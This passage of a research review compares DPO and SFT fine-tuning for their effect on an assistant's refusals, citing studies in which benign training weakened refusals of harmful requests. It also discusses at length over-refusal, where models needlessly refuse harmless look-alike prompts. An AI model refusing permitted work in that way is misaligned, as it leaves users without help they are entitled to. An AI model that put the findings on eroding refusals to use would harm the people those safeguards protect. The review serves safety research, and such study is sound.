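*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, summarizes *RL's Razor* as showing that negative gradients have no discernible effect. That summary is too strong for a deployer's purposes. The comparison covered one task and one model, and it used SimPO, which, unlike DPO, has no reference model. The incorrect answers came from an outside model, so the experiment didn't include the pairs that Razin and colleagues found most dangerous, which are two similar replies from the assistant itself. The tests of earlier abilities covered areas such as general knowledge, common sense and programming, but not whether the model still refused harmful requests.

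Razin and colleagues' data separate the two features in the opposite way. The assistants had written all the replies themselves before training, so the data were offline but close to what the assistants would already write, and refusals fell sharply. Refusals held up when the replies came from other models, which should have pulled the assistants further from where they started. Adding an SFT term also prevented the drop, without any change to the data. The most likely cause in this case is the downward push on rejected answers that resemble the preferred ones. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates DPO's upward and downward pushes and finds that, late in training, the downward push shapes the model's behaviour outside the training distribution, which would include how a shop's AI assistant responds to a request for malware. The influence may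 be beneficial in that study, which suggests it helps DPO generalize better than SFT.

The two lines of evidence are compatible if they concern different kinds of loss. Training on offline data seems to erode earlier abilities generally, under both DPO and SFT. Rejected answers add a more specific risk, displacement, which SFT on equivalent data largely avoids. Neither experiment tests this directly for refusals. A direct test would need the four-way design of *RL's Razor*, with DPO instead of SimPO and ordinary product data instead of chemistry questions, and a count of refused harmful requests before and after training.

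## Refusals after training on general helpfulness preferences

Many preference pairs reward the more useful, accurate or complete answer and don't concern refusals. A deployer might train on them to get a better assistant. UltraFeedback, one popular public collection of such pairs, has about 64,000 prompts with four model-written answers each, which GPT-4 scored for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. In the version prepared for DPO, the top-scoring answer is the preferred one, and the rejected answer is chosen at random from the other three.

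Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that full supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on benign examples can weaken the safety of an aligned model. Two later studies tested whether DPO has the same effect, both using UltraFeedback. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) reported that refusals of harmful requests fell by 32 percentage points. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues, 2025) found only a small average change in safety, and little difference between DPO and SFT.

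### A 32-point drop in a small model

Lu and colleagues made their own small assistants so that they could control every stage of training. They started from OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about 1 billion weights, using a copy saved after about 49 billion of its roughly 4 trillion pretraining tokens. From this copy they made six branches and trained each on 500 million more tokens of a single kind of text, such as web pages, mathematics or safety material. All six then went through SFT on 100,000 instruction examples, some of which teach refusals, followed by one pass of DPO over 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs. For DPO, β was 0.1 and each branch's post-SFT model served as its reference model.

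The refusal tests used three sets of harmful requests: AdvBench, which has 520 blatantly harmful instructions; several hundred prompts from the BeaverTails safety data set; and 200 unsafe prompts from XSTest that are worded much like harmless ones. A reply counted as a refusal if its first 300 characters contained one of ten phrases, such as "I cannot". Lu and colleagues measured the drop in refusals across the DPO stage alone.

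The branch that had finished on web text refused 89.5% of the requests before DPO and about 57% afterwards, averaged over the three sets. The refusal rate fell by 11.7 points on AdvBench, 33.0 on BeaverTails and 51.9 on XSTest. Refusals fell least on the most obviously harmful requests, so a deployer that tested only with such requests would have missed most of the decline.

Lu and colleagues checked the phrase count by generating the replies again and scoring them with WildGuard, a model that classifies replies by meaning. The two methods agreed on 97–99% of replies, so the drop is unlikely to be an artefact of the phrase list.

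The models also gained little from the training. After DPO, the web-text branch ranked the preferred answer above the rejected one in 49.3% of held-out UltraFeedback pairs, which is no better than chance, although the gap between the two answers had shifted slightly toward the preferred one. In the one run where Lu and colleagues measured the change in weights, each layer changed by only about 0.17% of its size, which was enough to remove more than a third of the refusals.

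The loss doesn't depend on the extra web text, since a branch that skipped the additional pretraining lost even more, 37.8 points. It also isn't specific to OLMo. Pythia-1B, a model from a different family, lost 25.3 points after the same treatment.

The table shows the average refusal loss, in percentage points, after four kinds of training that started from the same SFT models. It also includes the branch that finished on safety text.

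| Training after SFT | Web-text branch | Safety-text branch |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| DPO on about 20,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons | 9.1 | 6.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on greatest common divisors | 16.9 | 6.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on Countdown arithmetic | 18.2 | 10.5 |

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The run trained on these votes had a smaller loss than the run trained on GPT-4's scores, but it was also much shorter, at about 160 training steps instead of 469. The loss per step was nearly the same in the two runs, about 0.06 and 0.07 points. The amount of training therefore explains the difference at least as well as whether the preferences came from people or GPT-4. A lower learning rate also reduced the loss.

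If refusals fell at a steady rate, a deployer with 1,000 pairs and the same batch size would take eight steps, and refusals would fall by about half a point. This is only a rough guide. Deployers often make several passes over a small data set with smaller batches, which means many more steps, and each step may not reduce refusals by the same amount.

### Losses without preference pairs

Lu and colleagues also trained the models with GRPO, one of the reinforcement learning methods that Shenfeld and colleagues tested. One task was to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 1,000. Accuracy rose from near zero to 59%, and refusals fell by 16.9 points in the web-text branch. The other task, Countdown, was to reach a target number by doing arithmetic with a few given numbers, and refusals fell by 18.2 points after training on it.

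These tasks contain no preference pairs, conversations or harmful requests, so DPO is not the only kind of training that can reduce refusals. Likelihood displacement, the fall in the preferred answer's probability, may have contributed to the loss of refusals after training on UltraFeedback, but it can't explain the arithmetic result, because the arithmetic data had no preferred answers. That data also can't have taught the models that refusing is bad, as preference pairs in which the refusal is the rejected answer might. A simpler explanation is that this model's refusals were fragile, and training on almost anything else weakened them.

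The arithmetic result also complicates Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that models forget less when they learn from their own attempts. Lu and colleagues' model learned from its own attempts, with a penalty for moving away from the SFT model, and still lost a large share of its refusals. This may be because it could hardly do the task at first and had to change a great deal to learn it. Refusals may also be easier to lose than the general abilities Shenfeld and colleagues tested.

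No SFT run used the same arithmetic problems or the preferred UltraFeedback answers. Deployers therefore can't tell whether SFT on equivalent data would have caused a larger or smaller drop than the 32 points seen with DPO.

### Safety text late in pretraining

Lu and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether the last text in pretraining affects how well refusals survive later training. For the safety-text branch, they used harmful scenarios with unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. After SFT, this branch refused 88.2% of harmful requests, slightly fewer than the web-text branch, but its refusal rate fell by 24.0 points during DPO, compared with 32.2 for the web-text branch. Two models can therefore have nearly the same refusal rate when a deployer receives them and different rates after identical training.

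The safety text had to come last. With equal amounts of safety text and filtered web text, the average loss was about 21 points when the safety text came second and about 36 when it came first. The protection doesn't seem to come from memorized refusals. Another branch, trained on text about how AI models should behave, showed no consistent protection, even though that text contained more refusal phrases than the safety text.

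The safety-text branch also kept more of its needless refusals. Lu and colleagues tested both branches on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless or borderline prompts that models tend to refuse, and on a matching set of toxic prompts. The safety-text branch's refusal rate fell by 13.5 points less than the web-text branch's on the harmless set and by 11.3 points less on the toxic set. It kept more refusals in general and was no better at distinguishing harmful from harmless requests. That would be a drawback for a deployer that ran DPO partly to cut needless refusals.

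WildGuard separately rated how harmful the replies were, and these ratings differed at most weakly between the branches. The safety-text branch also scored 0.9 points lower on average on four tests of general ability. The higher over-refusal may not be inevitable, though. In the Pythia experiment, both branches refused about 38% of the harmless prompts, even though the protection was stronger, at 14.8 points.

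Tests of persona and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) gave no consistent result. The branches ranked differently on sycophancy depending on the scoring method, so the safety text seems to affect only refusals.

This protection is of limited practical use to deployers, because they receive models that have already finished pretraining. The effect also shrank as the 500 million tokens became a smaller share of the training data. It fell from 9.1 points after 49 billion tokens of earlier training to 3.0 points after 504 billion, which is less than the variation between runs, and to about 0.5 points after 4 trillion. A developer would presumably need far more safety text to get the same effect in a fully trained model.

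### SFT and DPO in finished assistants

Taraghi and colleagues worked with models much closer to those that deployers use: Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-it. They chose four lightweight tuning methods after surveying the models that people share on Hugging Face. The methods were LoRA; IA³, which trains a few vectors that scale signals inside the model; and Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning, which train only artificial tokens placed before the user's text.

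The comparison of SFT with DPO used five passes over about 20,800 UltraFeedback examples, at a low learning rate (0.00002) and a high one (0.001), with each run repeated three times. The SFT runs presumably used the preferred answers, which would make the data equivalent for both methods. The safety test was HEx-PHI, Qi and colleagues' set of 330 harmful prompts in eleven categories. Llama Guard 2, a content classifier, labelled each reply safe or unsafe, and the safety score is the percentage of safe replies.

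SFT and DPO differed by less than 1 point in median safety change and by less than 2 points in mean change, and neither difference was statistically significant. The SFT results varied much more, with a standard deviation of 9.85 points compared with 3.45 for DPO. Based on these figures, a deployer can expect about the same average loss of safety from either method, but SFT is more likely to produce an unusually good or bad result.

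How much weight this deserves depends on which runs were compared. Gemma had no DPO runs because the software didn't support them. It was also the only one of the four models whose average safety fell significantly under fine-tuning, so including its SFT runs would have unfairly made SFT look worse than DPO. Taraghi and colleagues avoided this by comparing only runs whose other settings were identical. That rule excludes Gemma and all SFT runs with a different data set or number of passes from the DPO runs, leaving at most 24 matched configurations (three models, four tuning methods and two learning rates), each averaged over up to three runs.

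Taraghi and colleagues also found that SFT changed safety significantly compared with the original models, while DPO did not. Unlike the previous comparison, this one used every available run, so the SFT group was larger and included Gemma. The contrast is therefore poor evidence that DPO is safer.

Ten of the 264 tuned models produced invalid probabilities and couldn't generate text normally. Six of the ten came from DPO at the high learning rate, where one run in six failed this way. Taraghi and colleagues excluded these models, along with 19 whose conversational quality had collapsed, and they acknowledge that this may hide the worst cases. DPO's low standard deviation therefore describes only the remaining runs. A deployer would notice a model that can't produce text, so these failures are less dangerous than an assistant that chats normally but has stopped refusing.

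DPO may also look stable because it changed the models little. The DPO models did not differ significantly from the originals in safety, social bias or conversational quality. Both methods used the same learning rates and number of passes over the data, but the models may not have learned equally much from it. A better test for a deployer would be to train a model with each method until both achieved the same improvement in the product, and then compare what each model lost.

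The pooled results hide large differences between the four tuning methods. For each method, the table shows the average change in safety after five passes of SFT on UltraFeedback at the low learning rate, and how often the method appeared among the nearly 50,000 tuned models in the Hugging Face survey.

| Tuning method | Change in safety score (points) | Models in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | +4.9 | 48,007 |
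| IA³ | +1.0 | 100 |
| Prompt-Tuning | −6.3 | 640 |
| P-Tuning | −15.3 | 448 |

About 96% of the surveyed models use LoRA, but LoRA makes up only about a quarter of the comparison between SFT and DPO. Much of the variation under SFT probably comes from the two prompt-based methods, which few deployers use. With LoRA, SFT on helpfulness data didn't reduce safety on average.

This gain may not hold for every model, because an average across models can rise even if a well-protected one becomes slightly less safe. Before tuning, Llama gave safe replies to 93.9% of the prompts and Mistral to only 55.2%, so Mistral had far more room to improve, and its safety often rose with LoRA.

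Taraghi and colleagues also ran SFT on CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming exercises, and safety again fell on average. Overall safety did not differ significantly between these runs and matched runs on conversational data, so the topic of the data seems to have mattered little. The experiment did not include DPO.

### Why the two results differ

Part of the apparent disagreement comes from the studies' different comparisons. Lu and colleagues compared a model before and after DPO, whereas Taraghi and colleagues mainly compared DPO with SFT. DPO and SFT could cause equal losses in safety even if both losses were large. But the tuned assistants also lost little safety compared with their starting points, with an average change over all runs of −2.58 points, which wasn't significant. Several differences in study design could explain the remaining disagreement.

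| | Lu and colleagues | Taraghi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1 billion weights, brief pretraining, one round of SFT | Finished assistants with 7–8 billion weights |
| Trained parts | Apparently all the weights | Small added parts |
| UltraFeedback pairs for DPO | 60,000, one pass | About 20,800, five passes |
| Learning rate for DPO | 0.0000005 | 0.00002 or 0.001 |
| What counts as a loss | Fewer replies with a refusal phrase | Fewer replies labelled safe |

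The amount of prior pretraining is the best-supported factor, because Lu and colleagues varied it directly. They repeated the procedure starting from a copy of OLMo-2-1B pretrained on about 4 trillion tokens. After the same SFT and DPO, the web-text branch still refused 99.7% of AdvBench requests, 84.7% of the unsafe XSTest prompts and 70.9% of BeaverTails prompts.

These scores were measured only after DPO, so they give only an upper limit on the loss. Refusal rates can't exceed 100%, so the model lost at most 0.3 points on AdvBench, 15.3 on XSTest and 29.1 on BeaverTails. The average loss is therefore at most about 15 points, less than half that of the less mature model, and is probably lower because few models start at 100%. The difference is large on XSTest, where the less mature model lost 51.9 points. On BeaverTails, the upper limit is too close to the less mature model's loss of 33.0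 points to show much.

Maturity includes safety training as well as longer pretraining, and the commercial assistants have had more safety training than a single round of SFT. Meta trained Llama 3 to refuse unsafe prompts and answer borderline ones, first with SFT and then with DPO. Mistral AI states that its model has no moderation mechanism. In the experiments of Taraghi and colleagues, Llama's safety was the most stable across tuning methods and Mistral's varied the most. The two models also differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that thorough safety training made the difference, but it is consistent with the OLMo result.

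Lightweight tuning might also have protected the larger assistants. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, however, training fewer parameters did not consistently do less damage. Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning reduced safety the most, even though they leave every original weight unchanged. Larger LoRA matrices, which have more parameters to train, did slightly better than small ones, with the average gain rising from 4.9 to 7.1 points as the rank (a measure of their size) went from 4 to 16. Neither study trained the same assistant with and without adapters, so the effect of full training remains uncertain.

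In the small models, lowering the learning rate from 0.0000005 to 0.0000002 reduced the loss of refusals. In the larger assistants, a fiftyfold difference in learning rate had no significant effect on overall safety, although this result is less reliable because failed runs were excluded. The rates in the two studies aren't directly comparable, because adapters normally need much higher rates than full training. The number of examples is also unlikely to explain the studies' different results. The larger assistants saw about 104,000 examples (five passes over 20,800 pairs), more than the 60,000 in the small-model study.

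The scoring method probably explains some of the gap. Suppose a user asks how to make a bomb and the model replies, "Bombs are dangerous devices with a long history." This reply neither refuses nor helps, so the phrase-based method counts it as a lost refusal, but a safety judge would probably label it safe. A small model with little pretraining will probably produce many such replies. The two OLMo branches had clearly different refusal rates after DPO but only slightly different harm ratings, which suggests that many of the lost refusals weren't replaced by harmful answers.

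Both scores can still be correct. The safety score is more relevant to a deployer who cares mainly about harmful output. But a weak model that no longer refuses is safe only because it can't do what the user wants, and losing refusals could be serious in a more capable assistant. The choice of judge is unlikely to account for a gap of this size. When Taraghi and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label some of the same replies, its labels matched Llama Guard 2's for 86–93% of them, depending on the tuning method, and gave the same ranking of methods.

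### Earlier and related comparisons

An older study compared the two methods on preferences for helpfulness, and DPO did better in an assistant already trained to follow instructions. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2024), in *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques*, trained four models of about 7 billion weights with LoRA and a memory-saving variant, QLoRA. They used the helpfulness labels in BeaverTails, with 11,200 training examples for each method. In one test, they gave the models 1,000 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text and scored the output with a classifier. The table shows the QLoRA scores, where higher means less toxic.

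| Starting model | Before training | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1.27 | 1.15 | 2.17 |
| Mistral-7B, pretrained only | 1.26 | 1.57 | −9.38 |

With the instruction-tuned model, DPO reduced toxicity and SFT increased it slightly. DPO also improved the model more for ordinary use. Its win rate against GPT-4 on general questions was 15.3% after DPO and 8.1% after SFT. With the pretrained model, DPO gave very poor results. The less mature model also did far worse in the OLMo experiments. Thakkar and colleagues suggest that a model has to be reasonably good at judging answers before DPO can work, since the method uses the model itself in place of a separate reward model.

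The result is now mainly of historical interest. The SFT runs used four times the learning rate of the DPO runs and larger LoRA matrices, so the training objective wasn't the only difference. BeaverTails was built for safety research and contains many harmful prompts, so it differs from a typical deployer's data even when the labels concern helpfulness. Toxicity also differs from compliance, because a polite answer can explain how to commit fraud. A test closer to refusals used 200 harmful questions and a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards. About 10% of these attacks failed against the assistant Vicuna after training with either method.

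Later safety comparisons have mostly used preference pairs that teach safety, so they don't show how training on general helpfulness preferences affects refusals. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with SFT and then applied several preference methods. On two sets of harmful prompts from outside the training data, the SFT model complied with 57.9% and 91.4% of requests, and the DPO model with 12.6% and 2.6%. The DPO data contained about 10,800 safety pairs and the SFT data contained none, so these figures don't isolate the effect of DPO itself.

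A fairer contrast within the same study is between DPO and ORPO, a method that supplements the ordinary SFT loss with a comparison of the two answers in each pair. The ORPO model was trained on the same mixture of general and safety pairs as the DPO model, and it complied with 39.0% and 50.1% of the harmful requests. Janiak and colleagues suspect that the SFT part of the loss limits how far the training generalizes to new prompts, though ORPO also used a different learning rate. If they are right, what a model learns from the pairs generalizes more widely with DPO than with SFT. That would help when the pairs teach safety, but it could do harm when they teach the model to always give a fuller answer.

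In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested whether safety training on one topic carries over to another. They trained pretrained models on safety pairs about cybercrime and then asked about violence and physical harm. The safety score is the share of replies that an automated moderation service didn't flag. KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single answers marked good or bad, raised OLMo-3-7B's score on violence from 48% to about 76%. When SFT on the cybercrime data came first, the score reached only 62%. The gap was larger for Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 70.5% after KTO alone and 35.5% after SFT and KTO.

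The experiments by Karouzos and colleagues show that a first round of SFT can greatly change how far safety training generalizes. But their models had not yet been trained as assistants and had few refusals to lose, whereas a deployer starts with an assistant that already refuses. The results therefore don't clearly count against the advice of several providers to run SFT before preference tuning. The experiments also don't measure how many existing refusals SFT or DPO would remove when the preference pairs reward only helpfulness.

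## Pairs that prefer an answer to a refusal

Training on general helpfulness pairs can weaken refusals that none of the pairs cover, as Lu and colleagues found in their small OLMo models. A deployer whose assistant refuses too many ordinary customers can reduce refusals more directly by training on pairs in which the preferred reply answers a harmless question and the rejected reply refuses it. Whether the model also refuses fewer harmful questions depends on what it learns from the pairs and on how closely its weights connect the two kinds of refusal.

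### Three lessons in one pair

A model could fit the pair about killing a frozen Python process by learning to answer that one question, by learning to answer questions that only sound violent, or by learning not to refuse anything. The table gives invented figures for each case. In all three cases, the probabilities of the two Python replies change as they do in the first worked example of the DPO loss, so the loss falls to 0.47.

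| What the model has learned | Refusals of the Python question | Refusals of "How do I shoot a portrait at night?" | Refusals of a request for a phishing email | DPO loss on the Python pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 60% | 50% | 95% | 0.69 |
| Answer this question | 3% | 50% | 95% | 0.47 |
| Answer questions that only sound violent | 3% | 3% | 95% | 0.47 |
| Don't refuse | 3% | 3% | 20% | 0.47 |

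The deployer wants the model to answer questions that only sound violent. The loss can't favour that outcome because it includes only the two replies to the Python question, and SFT on the preferred reply is just as ambiguous. Adding more harmless questions would only partly help. A thousand varied pairs would be hard to fit with narrow fixes for particular questions, but a model that never refuses would fit them all perfectly.

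A model can also learn too little from its pairs. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian Portuguese model, describes three attempts to teach refusals with DPO. One attempt used the model's own harmful replies as the rejected answers and good refusals as the preferred ones. None of the three reversed the model's compliance with harmful requests. A deployer therefore can't tell from the training loss what a model has learned, and has to test it on prompts outside the pairs.

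### Why the two kinds of refusal are linked

In Ren and Sutherland's analysis, a training step on one example changes the reply to another more when the factor $\mathcal{K}$ linking them is larger. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, measured this factor for harmful prompts and for harmless look-alikes, such as a question about eliminating jobs at a company. (This is a different group from the one behind the OLMo experiments.) They ran SFT on three pretrained models, using 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. Refusals of harmful prompts and of look-alikes rose together. After training, the two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, gave safe replies to over 90% of harmful prompts but also refused more than 20% of the look-alikes.

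The value of $\mathcal{K}$ between the two groups was high from the start and hardly changed during training. In the smallest model, the probability of refusing even an ordinary question about hurricanes reached about 10% for part of training. The measurement of $\mathcal{K}$ used only 25 prompts of each type and the first token of each reply, which largely determines whether the reply becomes a refusal.

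The two rates can also move together when the training data contain no harmful prompts. Karaman, Zabir and colleagues (2024), in *POROver*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on 20,000 ordinary instructions and varied only the answers. With answers from GPT-3, the model replied safely to 59.9% of harmful test prompts and complied with 98.3% of harmless prompts that resembled them. With answers from the newer GPT-4o, selected for helpfulness, it replied safely to 91.6% of the harmful prompts but complied with 92.0% of the harmless ones.

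Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, found that harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes formed visibly separate groups in a middle layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat, but the groups overlapped more and more in later layers, closer to where the network produces its next word. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* casts more doubt on the middle layers, reporting that internal features of recent models still don't separate the two kinds of prompt reliably. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) likewise connects over-refusal to a boundary region where models fail to distinguish harmless from harmful content.

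Chen and colleagues also found that the gradients for refusing different harmful requests were very similar, so their effects add up over many examples, whereas the gradients for helpful answers pointed in scattered directions. The gradient for refusing a harmful request was also closer to the gradient for refusing a harmless look-alike than to the gradient for answering that look-alike.

Chen and colleagues use these results to explain how training a model to refuse harmful requests spreads to harmless ones. But similarity between two gradients works in both directions, so training against needless refusals should spread to harmful requests as well. Write $g_h$ for the gradient of the log-probability of refusing some harmful request, and let $g_w$ and $g_l$ again belong to the preferred answer and the rejected refusal of a harmless pair. A small training step on the harmless example then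 changes the log-probability of the harmful request's refusal by approximately

$$\text{SFT: } \;\eta\; g_h\cdot g_w \qquad\qquad \text{DPO: } \;\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big(g_h\cdot g_w - g_h\cdot g_l\big)$$

The extra product in the DPO expression compares two refusals. If it is the larger of the two products, as the similarities in Llama-2-7B-Chat suggest, each DPO step on the harmless pair makes the model less likely to refuse the harmful request. SFT has no term that directly does this. However, the argument relies on one model's gradients during supervised safety training, not during DPO. It also doesn't show that SFT is harmless, because the gradient for a whole reply can hide an opposite effect on the first few words.

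### Separating the prompts first

If the link comes from the way a model represents prompts, developers could try to separate those representations before they teach refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* proposes doing this with a stage called contrastive refinement, which uses 500 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that resemble harmful prompts. It trains the network up to a middle layer and freezes the later layers, so that prompts of the same type get similar representations and prompts of different types get dissimilar ones. Safety SFT then proceeds as usual.

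The extra stage substantially reduced $\mathcal{K}$ between harmful prompts and look-alikes. The first number in each table cell is the percentage of OR-Bench look-alikes that the model answered, and the second is the percentage of harmful prompts that it answered safely.

| Model | Safety SFT | Safety SFT with answered look-alikes added | Contrastive refinement, then safety SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
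| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72 / 72 | 69 / 77 | 83 / 81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34 / 95 | 53 / 95 | 71 / 94 |
| Llama-3-8B | 59 / 93 | 59 / 91 | 85 / 91 |

The middle column gives results for SFT on both refusals of harmful prompts and answers to harmless ones. Compliance on OR-Bench rose a lot in one model, stayed the same in another and fell slightly in the third. The test was modest because the added harmless look-alikes all came from XSTest, a small hand-written set. Contrastive refinement used the same source and did better in all three models, with at most a slight loss of safety.

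It had other drawbacks. For the two larger models, a judge preferred the refined version's replies to those of ordinary safety SFT only about 46% of the time, and Llama's score on one test of science knowledge fell from 45% to 39%. Lu, Xu and colleagues also started from pretrained models with no refusals to lose, and their method comes before SFT and doesn't involve DPO. A deployer would have to apply it to an assistant that already refuses, and the experiment didn't test that. Even so, it shows that the link between the two kinds of refusal isn't fixed.

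Chen and colleagues intervene during safety SFT instead. When their method trains on an answer to a look-alike, it removes the part of the weight update that lies along the main directions for learning refusals. It doesn't change the updates for harmful prompts, because weakening those could make the model less safe. They report a relative reduction in over-refusal of up to 14% compared with the next-best method, with no loss of safety.

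### Showing both sides of the boundary

Preference data can remove some of the ambiguity. Suppose the deployer in the invented example adds a pair in which refusing to write the phishing email is preferred to writing it. A model that still refuses 95% of the time has a loss of 0.69 on this pair, the same as before training. The model that has learned not to refuse has a loss of 0.93, if it writes the email whenever it doesn't refuse. The pair's weight, $\sigma(-m)$, rises from 0.50 to 0.61, so training raises the probability of refusing more strongly.

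Karaman and colleagues tested this idea with DPO on a version of Llama-3.1-8B that they had first made very cautious through SFT. Before DPO, the model replied safely to 98.6% of OR-Bench's harmful prompts but answered only 57.6% of the harmless prompts that resemble them. When the model refused a harmless prompt, they paired its refusal with a helpful GPT-4o answer and marked the answer as preferred. For harmful prompts, they paired the safest of several GPT-4o replies with the least safe one and marked the safest as preferred.

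After DPO, the model answered 82.1% of the look-alikes and replied safely to 97.9% of the harmful prompts. Unsafe replies to the 655 harmful prompts rose from about 9 to about 14. The model's general usefulness and its resistance to three techniques for bypassing safeguards didn't change. Four other models, from the Phi, Falcon and Llama families, followed a similar pattern.

The size of the improvement partly reflects the choice of test. The look-alike prompts used in training came from the same automatically generated collection as the test prompts, though Karaman and colleagues removed the test prompts from the training data. On the separate XSTest set, compliance rose only from 89.2% to 90.8%, and safety stayed at 97.5%. The model had little room to improve on XSTest, so this result neither confirms nor refutes the larger gain.

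Karaman and colleagues also varied which harmful prompts went into the pairs. When they included none, the model became significantly less safe and only slightly more useful. They suspect that it had learned to comply with everything. The loosest selection rule, which accepted harmful prompts whose replies differed only weakly in safety, kept the model safe but made it much less useful, so the number and quality of the refusal examples also matter.

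The source of the preferred refusals can also matter. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares refusals written by people with refusals the model produced when instructed to. The model assigned a low probability to the human-written refusals before DPO, and training it to prefer them made it refuse too often and forget other abilities. Training it to prefer its own refusals made it decline unsafe requests without these side effects. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that training on answers far from a model's existing behaviour causes more forgetting.

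In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) tested two-sided data on four finished assistants in up to 60 languages. Their harmless test prompts keep the sentence structure of harmful ones but replace the dangerous words with harmless ones. They first ran SFT on refusals, harmless answers and general instructions, and then ran DPO on pairs sampled from the resulting model. Each table cell gives the percentage for the original assistant, after SFT, and after DPO, in that order.

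| Assistant | Harmful prompts with an unsafe answer | Matched harmless prompts refused | OR-Bench prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3 → 3.0 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 13.4 → 6.3 | 82.6 → 27.4 → 34.6 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3 → 3.0 → 1.3 | 23.2 → 13.5 → 6.0 | 83.2 → 45.6 → 38.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5 → 4.3 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 28.4 → 19.8 | 52.5 → 26.4 → 49.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 → 1.7 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 14.1 → 5.3 | 4.6 → 35.7 → 24.8 |

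On the matched prompts, DPO reduced needless refusals in every assistant compared with the SFT stage, while unsafe answers stayed rare. But needless refusals didn't always fall back to their original level. Olmo refused 2.7% of these harmless prompts before the deployer's training and 19.8% after it, so its deployer would have got a safer assistant with a serious over-refusal problem.

On OR-Bench, refusals rose during DPO in two assistants and fell in the other two. Both measures of over-refusal are imperfect. The judge model classified about 20% of the OR-Bench prompts as harmful, so the ideal refusal rate isn't zero. Human experts agreed with only 65% of the harmless labels in Neuwinger and colleagues' own data, and they often disagreed because a softened prompt still read as harmful. The SFT stage also caused most of the loss in general ability. Llama's score on a test of school mathematics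 fell from 84.0% to 67.9% after SFT, and DPO barely changed it.

### Fewer false refusals in Hausa

A study of Hausa, a major West African language, appears at first to show the same improvement. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, used software to translate preference pairs from an English safety data set. People corrected 3,000 of the translations, and another 7,000 were left uncorrected. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA, first using SFT on the preferred replies and then DPO on the full pairs. The language model Gemini judged the replies to 500 harmful and 200 harmless prompts.

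| Version | Harmful requests refused | False refusals | Helpfulness on harmless prompts | Language quality of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.000 | 0.096 | 0.256 | 0.021 |
| SFT, corrected data | 1.000 | 0.405 | 0.180 | 0.238 |
| SFT then DPO, corrected data | 1.000 | 0.110 | 0.255 | 0.023 |
| SFT, all data | 1.000 | 0.245 | 0.260 | 0.350 |
| SFT then DPO, all data | 1.000 | 0.110 | 0.235 | 0.036 |

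DPO lowered the false refusal rate to 0.110 with either data set and left the refusal rate for harmful requests at 1.000. But the quality of the refusals fell sharply, and the judge rated about 95% of them low. Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that models learn to refuse fluently from SFT and learn when to refuse from DPO.

The original model's scores make the second half of that conclusion doubtful. Before any training, its false refusal rate was 0.096, slightly lower than after DPO, and its refusals were almost as poor. On most measures, the DPO models are close to the model that Lemofouet and colleagues started with. DPO may therefore have mostly undone the effects of SFT, both the needless refusals and the better Hausa.

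The training data also give little reason to expect better judgment. Every pair concerns a harmful request, so the data include preferred refusals but no preferred answers to harmless questions. By the ambiguity argument, such pairs should encourage refusing in general. In the uncorrected part of the data, both replies were safe and differed only in quality. Razin and colleagues found that training on pairs of two refusals could make refusals less likely, but Lemofouet and colleagues didn't test whether that happened here.

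The perfect refusal rate includes replies that don't refuse, because the judge's instructions count a reply as safe if it contains harmless information. Lemofouet and colleagues print the replies to two harmful requests, and neither DPO model refuses either of them. Asked how to steal candles from a shop, one invents history about the brand and the other repeats itself incoherently. These replies are safe because nobody could use them, but they don't show that the models recognize a harmful request. The count of false refusals is similarly flawed because it includes unhelpful non-answers, such as a reply in Chinese to a question in Hausa.

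The loss of fluency may be specific to a language that the original model could hardly write. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) also reports that DPO alone improved safety but degraded the text, whereas SFT followed by DPO produced safe, fluent replies. In the Hausa study, doing SFT first did not prevent the loss of fluency.

### Whether SFT would be safer

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied SFT in *Safety Offset Learning* and concluded that harmless training data weaken safety when they move the model's boundary between refusing and complying. A deployer therefore can't judge the risk by screening data for harmful content alone. A deployer that wants fewer needless refusals is training the model to move this boundary, so the risk is present with both SFT and DPO.

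None of the studies with two-sided preference data shows whether DPO or SFT is riskier. Karaman and colleagues and Neuwinger and colleagues both ran SFT before DPO, and neither group compared DPO with further SFT on the preferred answers from the same pairs. DPO reduced over-refusal in those experiments partly because the SFT stage had caused so much of it.

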